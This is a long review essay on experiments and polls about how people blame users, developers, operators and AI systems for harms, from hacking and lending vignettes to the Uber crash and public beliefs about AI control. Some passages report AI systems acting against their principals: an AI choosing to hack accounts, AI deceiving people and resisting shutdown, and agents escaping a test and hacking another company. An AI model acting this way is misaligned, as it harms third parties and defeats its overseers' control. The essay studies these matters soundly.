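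The second experiment's story also mentioned Brown's political campaign, which the fourth's did not, and some participants may have blamed him more for wanting the money for politics. The first experiment is a closer match because its story didn't mention a campaign either. Brown's blame there was 45, so the drop is only 8.6 points, which could easily have occurred by chance (p is about .17, calculated from the published standard deviations). When Brown ordered the hacking himself, his blame was almost the same without the developer (86.8) as with the developer (87.5).

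### Splitting the AI in two

The AI in the fifth experiment consisted of a large language model, which interpreted Brown's request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which obtained the passwords and moved the money. When the AI chose to hack, participants rated blame at 79.3 for the tool, 69.9 for the language model and 28.2 for Brown. When Brown ordered the hacking, their ratings were 92.9 for Brown and about equal for the two components (49.7 and 48.1).

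In the first of these cases, people blamed the tool more than the language model, even though the model had directed it to hack the accounts. People therefore seem to assign blame for being closer to the harm as well as for choosing it, though the difference was only about nine points.

Brown's blame was even lower here than in the developer experiment, and 17 points below the first experiment's baseline. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. Carro and Lagnado inferred from the developer experiment that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge other humans. The split AI makes that doubtful, because it reduced Brown's blame without adding a human. They also offer a simpler explanation, that people spread responsibility over more parties when the story contains more of them. Participants apparently did this even though they rated each party separately.

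In the same paper, splitting the AI into two components reduced its average causation rating from 79.5 to 73.5. The paper reports a drop nearly twice as large, to 68.7, but that is the rating of the language model alone.

### Did participants think the user was in control?

Carro and Lagnado end by suggesting that people may assume humans retain ultimate control over AI, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure perceived control. They came closest when they asked how likely the loss would have been without each party, because this bears on what Alicke calls causal control.

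The answers to that question fit poorly with the idea that people blamed Brown because they thought he controlled the outcome. In the experiment with the developer, participants who read that Brown ordered the hacking rated the likelihood that the loss would have happened without him at 59 out of 100, and without the AI at 24. Perhaps they assumed that once such a system was on the market, some other criminal would have used it. They still rated Brown's blame at 87.5, presumably because he had intended the crime.

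In the second experiment, participants rated the AI's foresight at 68.9 when it chose to hack a bank and at 51.9 when it hacked the same bank on Brown's order, although they had no reason to think that it knew more in one case than in the other. They may have taken the choice as evidence that the AI understood the consequences, or this may be an example of Alicke's blame validation, which could also distort ratings of control.

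When Brown's vague request led to the hacking, people blamed the AI more than him. If they believed that users always keep control, they should have blamed Brown more in this story too. They might still believe that *developers* keep control, which would fit the developer's rating of 82.2. But the developer was careless or worse in both stories, and carelessness is enough to explain the blame. A better test would include a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution.

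The lack of such a developer also weakens Carro and Lagnado's claim that their results run counter to the responsibility gap. Matthias was concerned with harms for which no human is at fault, so participants who blame a negligent developer are not judging that kind of harm.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) found that, for legal decisions, ratings of human control and human responsibility both fell as the AI's involvement increased.

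### Lending teams

Four experiments from 2026, with 1,801 participants in total, come closer to showing what people assume about humans who work with AI. Participants read about a team in a bank's loan department, either an employee and an AI system or two employees. The two members shared the job of checking applications and deciding how much to lend. An audit then found the team responsible for an error, but participants were not told which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

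Participants gave the human employee more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. When the team had falsified a client's financial information, they gave the employee 64.6 points with an AI teammate and 51.4 with a human one. When the error was only wrong file numbers, which made extra work for another team, the figures were 65.0 and 53.8, so the seriousness of the harm made little difference. The gap averaged 10 points across the four experiments, and the researchers call the pattern AI-induced human responsibility.

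The gap also appeared when participants imagined being on the team themselves. In a story about discriminatory lending, they assigned themselves 47.8 points of responsibility if their teammate was an AI and 40.8 if it was a human colleague. In a story about loans that clients could not afford to repay, the figures were 58.9 and 48.5.

Because the slider divides a fixed total, it is equally accurate to say that people assign less responsibility to an AI than to a human colleague in the same position. In the discrimination story, though, participants who imagined working with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

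### Why people chose the human

In the experiment on falsified information and wrong file numbers, 602 participants also judged which team member had more autonomy, including freedom in planning the work, independence in making decisions, and say over how the team did things. On a scale where 50 meant equal autonomy, they placed the employee at about 53 when the teammate was human and about 70 when it was an AI.

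The story assigned the same tasks to the human and the AI, so it gave participants no reason to think the human had more discretion. They brought that assumption with them. This is better evidence than the hacking experiments provide that people assume humans are in charge, but it is still indirect, because having more discretion than an AI teammate is different from being able to stop or correct it. An employee could have plenty of freedom in her own work but no way to see what the AI had done to a client's file.

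The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. The AI teammate raised the human's responsibility by 12.2 points overall, and perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of those points, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained.

Even the 5.3 points may not reflect cause and effect. The researchers assigned teammates at random, but they didn't vary autonomy itself, and they asked about it only after participants had rated responsibility. Someone who had just moved a slider towards the employee might have moved the next ones the same way to be consistent. A proper test of the explanation would have to tell some participants that the AI had wide discretion and others that it had little.

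Another of the lending experiments, with 601 people, tested mind perception as a rival explanation. When participants rated how much of a mind a teammate had, they gave an AI 3.6 out of 7, their own human colleague 4.6, and someone else's 5.0. But these ratings didn't predict how they divided responsibility. In Joo's first study, by contrast, people who saw more mind in an AI gave it more responsibility.

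However, the design of the lending experiments favored autonomy over mind as the explanation. Participants rated autonomy and responsibility on the same kind of slider, which compared the two team members, but rated mind on a seven-point scale that covered only the teammate. Measures with the same format tend to correlate for that reason alone. The researchers also did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. This is a bigger concern for the explanation than for the basic effect, which appeared in all four samples.

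### Known and unknown choices

Participants in the hacking experiment knew who had chosen the harmful act, and when the AI chose to hack the bank, they blamed it more than its user. Participants in the lending experiments knew only that the team had made an error, and they held the employee more responsible than the AI. This difference in what participants knew may explain why the results seem to contradict each other.

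As in the studies by Meier and colleagues, people who know which party did wrong mostly blame that party. When people don't know, they tend to guess that the human was making the decisions. Both findings can therefore be right. In the role swap, people blamed Brown more than the AI for identical conduct, which is also consistent with a tendency to blame the human more.

In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), survey respondents read about patients harmed in surgery involving robots and named the responsible party. When the surgeon was the main decision-maker, 48.9% of answers named the surgeon. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, 39.5% still named the surgeon, while 25.1% named the manufacturer and 21.3% named the hospital. But when a robot malfunctioned while carrying out a surgeon's plan, 63.4% named the manufacturer. Respondents shifted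 responsibility away from the surgeon more when they knew the equipment had failed than when the robot had greater autonomy.

This explanation is still an inference, because the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. Participants in the hacking experiments rated each party separately, while those in the lending experiments divided a fixed total. The AI was also a teammate in the lending experiments, not a tool that someone was using. A direct test would keep the lending story and vary what the audit found. If the explanation is right, participants should assign most of the responsibility to the AI when the audit shows that it falsified the files without the employee's knowledge. The lending researchers suggest that their effect might reverse if people learned that the AI had broad authority of its own.

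### Judging one's own mistakes

People accepted more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI, which is surprising because an AI seems an easy scapegoat. Gaczek and Leszczyński found that marketing managers who worked directly with AI also felt more responsible for ethically questionable decisions and became less willing to make them, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendations also received more blame for bad outcomes than those who relied on a human team that used AI tools.

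Other research finds that people sometimes blame the AI. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Bocian and Dong (2024) report that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors. They did this less when the researchers had them reflect on their reliance on it.

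One of the lending experiments found both tendencies in the same sample, so these results are less contradictory than they look. Participants gave themselves less responsibility than they gave another employee in the same position, which is the usual self-serving bias. But they gave both themselves and the employee more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human. People may therefore use an AI as an excuse while finding it less convincing than blaming a human colleague.

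The lending participants also risked nothing by accepting responsibility, because the bank and the error were imaginary. The students were explaining answers they had actually given, which put them closer to the position of an employee facing a real audit. Such an employee would have a much stronger motive to blame the software.

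## Are people blamed for failing to use a control they could not use?

Observers do, at least sometimes, blame people for failing to use a control they could not use. When an AI system causes harm, observers blame a person more if that person could in principle have taken over, and they seem to pay little attention to whether taking over would have helped. They even assign some responsibility to people who they agree had no control over the machine.

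### Having a manual mode

Some automated machines have a manual mode that gives control back to the human. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) argue in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people want this option even when the machine works better without it, and that they are blamed more for the machine's failures when they have it.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Dinerstein (2024), a physician, describes one of their experiments, in which 97 Americans chose between two cars that could drive themselves without supervision. The cars were identical except that one also had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most participants wanted the manual mode, even though the automated mode had a better driving record than humans, arrived sooner and caused less wear. This means that many buyers would pay extra for a feature that exposes them to blame, though the choice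 may be rational, since an owner may want to be able to move the car if its software stops working.

The researchers then told 136 Norwegians about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than a human driver, but one day it swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and their own anger. They also rated how liable the owner and the manufacturer were for the damage.

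Overall, participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so if there was a manual mode. People who owned cars with some self-driving ability gave the same pattern of answers.

Further experiments in Norway replaced the car with other machines. In the scenarios, a robot surgeon mistook a healthy artery for a tumour and killed the patient, an AI radiologist missed an early cancer, and a stock-picking robot put a widow's entire fortune into a company that went bankrupt hours later. In each case, a manual override shifted some liability from the manufacturer or hospital to the human operator, but participants still considered the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the operator.

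In the last experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. The researchers varied whether the car had a manual mode and whether the AI made mistakes as often as humans or less often. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the injury and thought more about what the human could have done differently. Both were associated with greater blame, even when the AI was the safer driver. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that participants imagined the human doing better at that moment, even though the AI was better on average.

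### Was the control really unusable?

Arnestad and colleagues conclude that a manual mode increases blame even when people lack the time or ability to use it. The story of the swerving car fits this conclusion well, because hardly anyone could switch modes and correct a swerve before the collision. Some of the other stories fit less well, because a radiologist can look at an X-ray again, and the financial planner had at least a few hours to notice that all of a client's money was in one company.

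The manual mode also added a decision to the story, because an owner who had one had chosen to let the car drive, while an owner without one had made no such choice after buying the car. Participants may have blamed the owner for letting the car drive, not for failing to take over. The researchers mention a legal principle, *actio libera in causa*, under which people are responsible for harm they could not avoid at the time if they had freely put themselves in that position. Drunk drivers are the usual example.

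If participants reasoned this way, they were blaming the owner for an earlier choice that the owner really did control. But it is hard to see what was wrong with that choice. Unlike a drunk driver who starts the car, an owner who leaves the safer driver in charge makes a crash less likely.

### The nurse in, on and out of the loop

The triage experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* varied the human's role instead of the machine's settings. The 260 participants in the first experiment rated how morally responsible the AI tool, the nurse, the hospital's IT staff and its board were for the patient's death. All of these ratings were similar whether the nurse had to authorise every ranking or only intervened when necessary.

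Taking the nurse out of the loop altogether changed her responsibility rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and changed the ratings for the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. Presumably participants held the nurse less responsible and the IT staff and the board more responsible. They held the tool about equally responsible whatever the nurse's role.

Participants apparently saw no important difference between a nurse in the loop, who approved the fatal ranking, and a nurse on the loop, who only failed to stop it. Many ethicists and regulators treat this distinction as important. As with the manual mode, participants seem to have cared mainly about whether the human had some option to intervene.

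The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the tool met the tracking and tracing requirements of meaningful human control. When the tool did not meet them, participants shifted responsibility towards the IT staff and the board, but their rating of the nurse did not change.

*In the loop, out of sync* calls the effect on the IT staff and the board pronounced, but it explained only about 2% of the variation in the IT staff's responsibility and 3% in the board's. By comparison, a difference of 1.39 standard deviations between two groups of equal size explains about a third of the variation. Participants noticed poor design, but the nurse's position in the loop affected their judgments far more.

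They also did not excuse the nurse for having to supervise a bad tool, although a tool that nobody understands must be harder to supervise. This is only indirect evidence that people ignore a supervisor's capacity to intervene. Tracing requires that someone, not necessarily the nurse, understands the system. A direct test would vary how much time and information the nurse has.

The source is also a conference abstract, which leaves out much of the wording and most of the numbers. The conference presentation was to include further scenarios, bringing the total to 3,700 participants. If the result holds in those scenarios, it matters for laws that require human oversight, because the public may blame a nominal overseer as much as one who makes the decisions.

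### Passengers who control nothing

If people blamed only those who had control, they would blame a passenger in a car without a steering wheel no more than one in an ordinary taxi. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) tested this in *Not in Control, but Liable?* with seven online experiments (six in China and one in South Korea) and 2,668 participants in total.

Participants read about a car that hit and injured a pedestrian who had suddenly stepped into the road. The occupant was either the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in a taxi with a human driver. Participants who read about a driverless car learned that it had no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could intervene. In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the occupant and one other party: the driver of the ordinary taxi, the manufacturer of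 the private car, or the manufacturer and operator of the driverless taxi. Participants were asked separately about causation, blame and legal responsibility, but their answers were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

Participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis. The combined difference across the five experiments in which participants judged someone else inside the car was 1.07 standard deviations for private owners and 0.67 for driverless taxi passengers. Participants still gave the occupants of driverless cars only a secondary share of the responsibility.

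This result could have been an artifact of dividing a fixed total, but the difference also appeared in an experiment in which 391 people rated the parties separately. It appeared again when 389 people imagined being in the car themselves, even though this gave them a reason to excuse someone with no control. Similarly, participants in the lending experiments accepted more responsibility when they imagined an AI teammate.

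Ownership explains part of the result, since participants held the private owner more responsible than the driverless taxi passenger in nearly every experiment. Rahwan and others have compared the owner of a machine to the owner of a dog that bites someone. But the driverless taxi passenger doesn't own the car, so ownership cannot explain why participants held that passenger more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

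### Foreseeability as a rival to control

Participants might have assumed, wrongly, that people in driverless cars have some influence over the driving. Zhai and colleagues therefore asked 395 people in China and 360 in South Korea how strongly they agreed that the occupant controlled the whole driving process. They asked this before participants read about the crash, so the desire to blame someone for the injury could not have affected the answers. Participants in both countries thought the three occupants had about the same amount of control, but held them responsible to different degrees.

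Participants who thought an occupant had more control tended to hold that occupant more responsible, with a correlation of 0.41 in China and 0.21 in South Korea. Perceived control therefore helps explain why some participants were harsher than others, but not why they were harsher towards people in driverless cars.

The researchers next tested *reasonable foreseeability*, meaning what a person ought to have expected given the information available. Another 369 people in China rated whether the occupant should have foreseen such an accident and the possible consequences of riding in that kind of car. Ratings were highest for the owner of the private driverless car and lowest for the ordinary taxi passenger. The owner also received about 2.0 more points of responsibility out of ten than the ordinary taxi passenger, and foreseeability accounted for 0.8 of those points in a mediation analysis.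 The driverless taxi passenger received about 1.1 more points than the ordinary taxi passenger, and foreseeability accounted for 0.5 of them.

More than half of each difference therefore remains unexplained. The measure of foreseeability is also less convincing than the measure of control, because participants answered it after assigning responsibility. Their answers could be another example of Alicke's blame validation.

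One experiment fits poorly with foreseeability as the main explanation. In it, 371 people read about cars that hit the pedestrian on their way to pick someone up. A person waiting for a driverless taxi has made the same choice as someone riding in one and can foresee an accident just as well, yet was held no more responsible than a person waiting for an ordinary taxi. Participants held the owner of a private driverless car more responsible than either, but only by 0.5 to 0.7 points out of ten. Being in the car seems to matter in itself, perhaps because people blame whoever is closest to the harm. Zhai and colleagues accept that closeness, or distrust of driverless cars, could explain part of their results.

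These experiments are nevertheless the best evidence so far that people can hold someone responsible without believing the person controlled the machine. They don't show that people ignore every kind of control, because the questions concerned control over the driving, and the owner and the passengers all controlled whether to get into the car. Participants may have thought choosing a driverless car was riskier and held the occupant responsible for that choice.

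Control over the driving clearly matters in other comparisons. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) found in *Human and machine drivers* that people held the human less responsible for a crash as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control. An experiment by Bennett and others found a similar decline, although about a third of participants still blamed the "driver" of a fully automated car. The word "driver" may have suggested that the person was driving. Apparently, people excuse the human more as the machine takes over, but still don't treat the human as an ordinary passenger.

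### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described a related pattern in real accidents before most of these experiments took place. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* when the system fails and the operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology.

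One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The operators had the authority to override the system, but they lacked the information to use it well.

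The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a less clear example. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but argues that they were badly placed to do so. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated flight, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. Regulators had certified the autopilot on the assumption that a pilot could take over when it stopped working. By that standard, the autopilot had not malfunctioned, and the pilots were the only part of the system that had failed.

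Elish also discusses a case in which operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its display had indicated that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians repeated the treatment. The press attributed the deaths to a computer error, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the public first heard about the overdoses almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. People may therefore excuse an operator if they learn from the start that the operator could not have known about the problem.

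Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame for machines. Headlines are an imperfect guide to what readers believed. In the manual mode experiments, participants still considered manufacturers and hospitals more liable than the humans using the machines. If operators are crumple zones, they absorb only part of the blame, at least when a questionnaire reminds people of the manufacturer.

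### The Uber crash in Arizona

Elish applied her idea to the death of Elaine Herzberg. A self-driving Uber test car hit Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed. As a result, it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

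The software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard at all if the crash had become unavoidable. Uber relied on the safety driver to act instead. But at the speed it was travelling, the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, so the safety driver could not have prevented the collision by braking at that point. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

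Vasquez probably could have used this control if she had been paying attention. She was supposed to watch the road herself, not wait for the software to notice a problem. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez had spent almost a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before impact, too late to respond.

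In 2019 Elish could still suggest that Vasquez might have been looking at the screen she used to monitor the car. Vasquez told investigators the same thing, but data from the screen showed that she had not been using it. This weakens the case as an example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had no effective control in the last second, but she had some a few seconds earlier and lost it because she was not watching. She is more like Alicke's man who locked himself out of his house than like a nurse with three seconds per patient.

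Elish's idea fits the company's side of the case better. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers had contributed to the crash. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each test car, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown drivers looking at their phones. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that humans are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and they become worse as failures become rarer. Uber should therefore have expected that Vasquez might not pay attention.

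Prosecutors treated Uber and its safety driver, Vasquez, differently. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. She recommended more investigation of the driver, and the police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

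The arguments at the hearing resembled those in the academic dispute. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that such a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers also disputed the account of the phone, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program on another device.

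No jury decided the case, so its outcome reflects the judgment of prosecutors and a judge, not laypeople. But Zhai and colleagues had studied how the public reacted to the crash, and they varied its details in a vignette experiment. Both methods showed that people, like the prosecutors, held the safety driver more responsible than Uber.

### When is the blame fair?

Blaming someone who could not have stopped a machine in time can be fair if that person did something wrong earlier. For example, it may have been wrong to delegate the task at all. The financial planner in the manual mode experiments was probably wrong to delegate, because he had a duty to his client and handed her whole fortune to a robot without limiting what it could buy. The owner of a car that drives more safely than a human probably isn't wrong to let it drive.

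The passenger in the driverless taxi is harder to judge, because the judgment depends on how safe such taxis are. If they hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, the passenger made the streets safer by choosing one. If they hit more, the passenger exposed others to an avoidable risk, and participants had some reason to say that the passenger should have foreseen it. But even then, a passenger can reasonably expect regulators and the operator to know more about the risk, so it seems excessive to blame the passenger for trusting them.

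The person may instead have failed to stay ready to intervene. This applies to Vasquez, who had accepted a job that consisted of paying attention. But the same reasoning applies to whoever designs the job. Uber knew that its software was still in development and would sometimes fail, and it had cameras it could use to check whether its drivers were watching.

A nurse did nothing wrong if she had no say in whether the hospital adopted its triage tool and paid full attention for the three seconds she had, even if her name is on the approval.

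The law can still make a blameless person pay. Zhai and colleagues describe a regulation in the Chinese city of Shenzhen under which the owner or user of a car with nobody in the driver's seat must compensate the victim of a crash, and may then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. Such a rule can be a practical way to compensate victims quickly, but Zhai and colleagues worry that it could encourage people to blame the owner.

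## Does the public believe that humans control AI systems?

Most Americans think it at least somewhat likely that AI will one day escape human control. There is much less evidence on whether they think humans control the systems in use today. But participants in the lending experiments seemed to assume something like human control, since they judged that the employee had more discretion than the AI, although the story gave them no reason to think so.

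Polls about "control" often combine several different beliefs. People can believe that humans control today's AI systems without believing that humans will control future ones, and they can hold either belief without thinking that they have any control over AI themselves. For example, a job applicant rejected by an AI tool may think that the employer controls the tool completely and that she has no say. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), about six in ten Americans said they want more control over how AI is used in their lives. This is evidence about their relationship with companies and governments, but it doesn't show whether they think those institutions control their AI systems.

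Wanting humans in charge is also different from believing that they are. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. People could oppose this because they think human supervision works well, or because they fear it is disappearing.

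### How people think chatbots work

People's ideas about how AI works provide some indirect evidence about today's systems. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, about 30% of whom used chatbots at least sometimes. They published the full dataset, which the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew what happens when a chatbot responds:

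| What a chatbot does when someone asks it a question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Only the 28% were right. The two most popular wrong answers both imply that designers have more control than they do. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer the wrong opening hours. If it had looked them up in a database, someone must have entered the wrong hours or failed to update them. If it had followed a script, someone must have written the false sentence. In either case, a person decided what the chatbot would say, and someone could find the mistake and correct it.

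A trained language model contains no such entry or sentence. During training, a program adjusts billions of numerical connection strengths until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The model then uses those numbers to produce its answer piece by piece. Developers choose the text, reward some kinds of answers in further training, write general instructions and filter the output. These steps make some answers more likely, but nobody approves each answer in advance or can open the model and delete a false one. This feature of neural networks led Matthias to argue that designers lose control over machines that learn.

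Many people also misunderstood how chatbots learn to write. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for writing, and another 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions, so 56% believed that humans had specified either the rules or the answers. Only 39% knew that the systems had learned from huge amounts of text.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the idea that they look up answers. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose the right answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But daily users were hardly better at judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, averaging 49% correct compared with 48% for all adults. Someone who had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate" would, on average,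 get about half right by guessing.

The Searchlight answers are weak evidence of what people believe about control. People who didn't know how a chatbot works may have picked the most familiar option. Those who chose the database may have been thinking of a search engine, whose owner doesn't write the pages it finds. The database answer is also less wrong than it would have been a few years ago, because many chatbots now search the web before answering, although the model still composes the reply.

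Only 51% of respondents knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up. Anyone who thinks that a chatbot retrieves stored answers will probably see a false answer as somebody's careless mistake, and so has a reason to blame developers. That would fit the written justifications that Lima and colleagues collected, many of which cited the machine's programming. But nobody has shown that people who think this way blame developers more than people who know that the model guesses words.

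### Deception and resistance to shutdown

If people think AI does only what its designers specified, they should also doubt that it can deceive humans or resist being switched off. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) offers some evidence on this. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. In its account of the results, the institute contrasts public caution with companies "racing" to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

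Respondents read a list of abilities and judged when AI would have each one, with options ranging from "already can" to "never". Just under half were right about AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer were right about its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. But many knew that AI can already recommend films and translate correctly, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions.

The correct answer for both deception and resistance to shutdown was "already can", so people who expected AI to resist shutdown within two or three years got the question wrong, even though they didn't expect humans to stay in control for long. People who were unsure didn't get it right either. The result suggests that in autumn 2025 most Americans did not think AI was already working against its operators, but it is weak evidence of how long they expected that to last.

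Opinion may have changed since then. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes this incident and reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight.

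People who knew more about AI's current abilities were more worried about losing control of it. Bryson Gillette gave respondents one point for each of 16 abilities they judged correctly. Among those who scored at least 12, 77% said the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who scored 7 or less. This counts against the idea that people fear losing control only because they know little about AI. But the scoring may explain part of the difference, because people earned points for thinking that AI can already deceive humans and resist shutdown.

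The sponsor's influence is a bigger concern for the questions about risk than for those about current abilities. Before judging the risks of superhuman AI, respondents read that many researchers think it could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, but the prospect of such rapid change could still have made losing control seem more plausible.

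### Expecting to lose control and worrying about it

In the poll that most directly addresses loss of control, 63% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced" that humans could no longer control it. Android Central reported this Yahoo/YouGov poll in November 2025. It was probably the Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October, which had a margin of error of 3.1 points.

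However, 61% in the same poll thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of respondents must have considered both outcomes likely, because the percentages add up to 124%. A system could escape control without being smarter than humans, but it is hard to see how AI could become *so intellectually advanced* that humans lose control of it without surpassing human intelligence. Some people probably used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible", or tended to agree with whatever prediction they read. The 63% therefore shows that most people take the idea of losing control seriously, but not that most firmly expect it.

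In another poll, Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These also add up to 63%, but the question was about the destruction of humanity rather than the loss of control, and over a third of the 63% saw only a moderate risk.

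Other pollsters asked about worry instead of likelihood. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can reasonably be very concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely. The threat also need not involve AI escaping control, because humans could use an obedient system to kill large numbers of people.

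Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use it to do harm.

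The two polls' results are consistent, though they look different. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one concern, so the 33% excludes people who worried about autonomous AI but worried more about human misuse. The CBS result suggests that there are many such people.

People who fear misuse are usually imagining an AI that does what its user wants. About half of Americans therefore seem to worry more about the wrong people controlling AI than about humans losing control of it. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy.

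### Do humanlike descriptions change people's minds?

Critics often argue that companies and journalists mislead the public about what AI systems are when they use phrases such as "the model thinks". If so, these phrases might also make people expect AI to escape control, or hold it responsible for harm. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysing responses from 815 US residents who were recruited online between January and May 2026 and had passed a reading test.

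Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest products or videos. The researchers edited the articles so that half the readers in each group saw anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to a machine. For example, some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

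Hou and colleagues measured judgments of responsibility by giving participants short cases of harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot telling a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most to least responsible, without ties. To measure fear of losing control, the researchers asked how strongly participants agreed with statements including one that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

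The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence that the language had no meaningful effect from inconclusive data.

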